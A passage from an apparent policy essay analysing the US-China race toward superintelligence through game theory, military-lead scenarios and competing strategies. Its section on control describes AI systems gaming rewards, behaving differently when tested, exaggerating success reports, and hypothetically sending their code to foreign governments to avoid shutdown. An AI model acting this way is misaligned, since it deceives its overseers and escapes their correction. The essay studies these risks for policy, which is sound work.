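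This conclusion depends on the value of racing alone, which is 2 in the table. Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 10, a complete victory 15 and any disaster 0. If a country had an independent 80 per cent chance of avoiding each of the three dangers (war, loss of control and a coup), racing alone would be worth about 7.7, and the country would hold back if it trusted its rival. With a 95 per cent chance of avoiding each, racing alone would be worth about 12.9, and the country would race even if it was certain that its rival would not. The situation would then be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

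Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, so the trust dilemma does not follow from their assumption about military advantage alone. It follows only if the dangers are large enough, or if governments care so much about survival that they value victory barely more than mutual restraint. Not every government has these priorities. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration says it is pursuing "global AI dominance".

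*The Manhattan Trap* itself gives an example in which racing is rational. The United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it builds. But if building also carried a 15 per cent chance of a ruinous war, the total risk would be 23.5 per cent, and holding back would be safer.

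Other models of the race assume different payoffs. RAND researchers have framed the choice to accelerate as a prisoner's dilemma. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also starts with a prisoner's dilemma, in which the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. Adding "wonder weapons" or pre-emptive strikes makes the model less stable. Cooperation can become possible when the model includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and misaligned AI.

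Root's result partly supports Katzke and Futerman's argument. A decisive advantage on its own makes cooperation harder, and only the dangers that come with it can make restraint attractive. Their argument is strongest against someone like Aschenbrenner, who already believes those dangers are large.

### Whether the leader controls its AI

An AI that its makers cannot control gives them no military advantage, however far ahead it is. Control is difficult partly because companies train AI by rewarding results. As Rendall and colleagues explain, a reward is only a rough substitute for what people want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn it. Training can also produce the right behaviour for the wrong reason. A system that obeys only because obedience earns rewards may behave exactly like one that shares its makers' goals, until it faces a situation that did not come up in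 training.

Rendall and colleagues say that AI systems have already knowingly broken rules meant to constrain them in order to earn rewards. They cite August 2026 reports by METR and OpenAI on a hacking incident involving AI agents and Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. They also cite OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra as evidence that leading models can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently as a result. A government could therefore test an AI thoroughly and still not know how it would behave in a war.

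These findings do not show that a superintelligence would turn against its makers, but even a mildly unreliable AI could make a lead much less useful. Suppose an AI has found 290 of a rival's 300 missile launchers. If it was rewarded in training for claiming success, it may report finding all 300. If the president believed the report and attacked, the rival could use the other 10 launchers to destroy several cities. A president who suspected the AI of exaggerating would have to give up the attack.

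An uncontrolled AI could also end the lead by helping the rival. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Lukas Gloor, who suggests that an AI might send copies of its code to foreign governments, with engineering instructions and a promise to help them dominate the world. It might do this to gain protection from people who wanted to switch it off. The rival could then have superintelligence within days, without stealing it.

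Experts disagree about how likely such behaviour is. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40 per cent saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. The question was not limited to superintelligence, and an AI that seeks power might fail to gain it.

No country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so rivals have a reason to share safety methods. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to share methods for controlling AI likewise. A leader could do this without losing much of its advantage, although a method that made AI more obedient might also make it more useful to an army.

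### The case for a two-year lead

Aschenbrenner thinks these dangers are a reason to get further ahead. A country with a two-year lead could take his six-month pause, or devote much of its computing power to making its AI safe, and still finish first. He does not think a treaty could solve the problem, because any country that secretly broke it might gain a decisive advantage within months. He argues that Cold War arms control was more stable because each side kept thousands of nuclear weapons, so a few more made little difference.

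Once it is clear that the United States will win, he wants it to offer China and other adversaries a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, they would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology. His model is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, in which countries that gave up the bomb got help with nuclear power.

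A believable offer would greatly affect the choice between waiting and attacking. If, in the earlier example, it reduced China's loss under American superiority from 100 to 40, bombing would never be the best choice, and sabotage would be better than waiting only if p was above about 57 per cent.

But China would have to trust the promise, because once an American victory was certain, it could not punish the United States for breaking its word. China would also have had strong reasons to attack in the months before the offer. The United States could avoid much of this problem by making the offer early, while China could still retaliate, but it would then have to share control before it had won.

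Rendall and colleagues also doubt Aschenbrenner's plan because it requires China not to start a preventive war, and then either to give in to American pressure or to be defeated with acceptable losses. The plan also requires an American government that cares about safety. They find little sign that the Trump administration does, and warn that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home.

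A longer lead gives the leader more time to make its AI safe, but it also gives the follower less hope of catching up and therefore more reason to attack. The current American lead of perhaps four to nine months may be short enough that China still hopes to catch up, but it leaves little room for a six-month pause. Still, Aschenbrenner is right that a very close race would be dangerous, and opponents of racing need to say what to do if the rival refuses to stop.

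### Riding out the danger or hurrying through it

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare to survive the transition to AGI, whoever gets there first, by making its AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's fast-changing AI weapons. It does not propose slowing AI down or winning the race.

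This approach draws on the Cold War, when both superpowers built forces that could survive a surprise attack, so neither had to fire first for fear of losing its weapons. Similarly, a country that could survive its rival's two-year lead would have less reason to attack. Much of the approach would be useful even if Aschenbrenner is wrong, because better-protected power grids and nuclear forces would also help against ordinary enemies.

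Some parts of the strategy conflict with MAIM, however. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on AI projects remaining vulnerable to sabotage, while Frelinger and Mueller want the American AI industry to be harder to disrupt. If a lead could bring domination, hardening American data centres would take away China's last means of preventing it and might tempt China to attack before the work was complete. Defences against AI weapons are less threatening, unless they include a missile shield. If both countries had good defences against AI weapons, p would fall for both.

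In "Racing toward clarity", her chapter in a RAND collection written with colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues for developing AGI faster because this could make international relations more stable. She thinks the ambiguous period before AGI is especially dangerous and that faster progress would shorten it. Once AGI exists, she adds, it might also help governments avoid misjudging each other.

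Her argument works only if faster development does not make each year much more dangerous. Suppose the period before AGI would last six years, with a 5 per cent risk of a major war in each. The total risk would be about 26 per cent. Halving the period would reduce the total to about 14 per cent if the yearly risk stayed the same, but would increase it to about 32 per cent if the yearly risk rose to 12 per cent. The two paths are equally dangerous when the yearly risk on the faster one is just under 10 per cent.

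Pruet and colleagues give a reason to expect the yearly risk to rise, since a country that thinks it has no time to respond is more likely to attack. Very fast progress might instead lower the risk by leaving a rival no time to notice, but a government could not count on that. Reaching AGI also would not end the danger if superintelligence came soon after. The trailing country might then know exactly how far behind it was, but it would still have a reason to attack.
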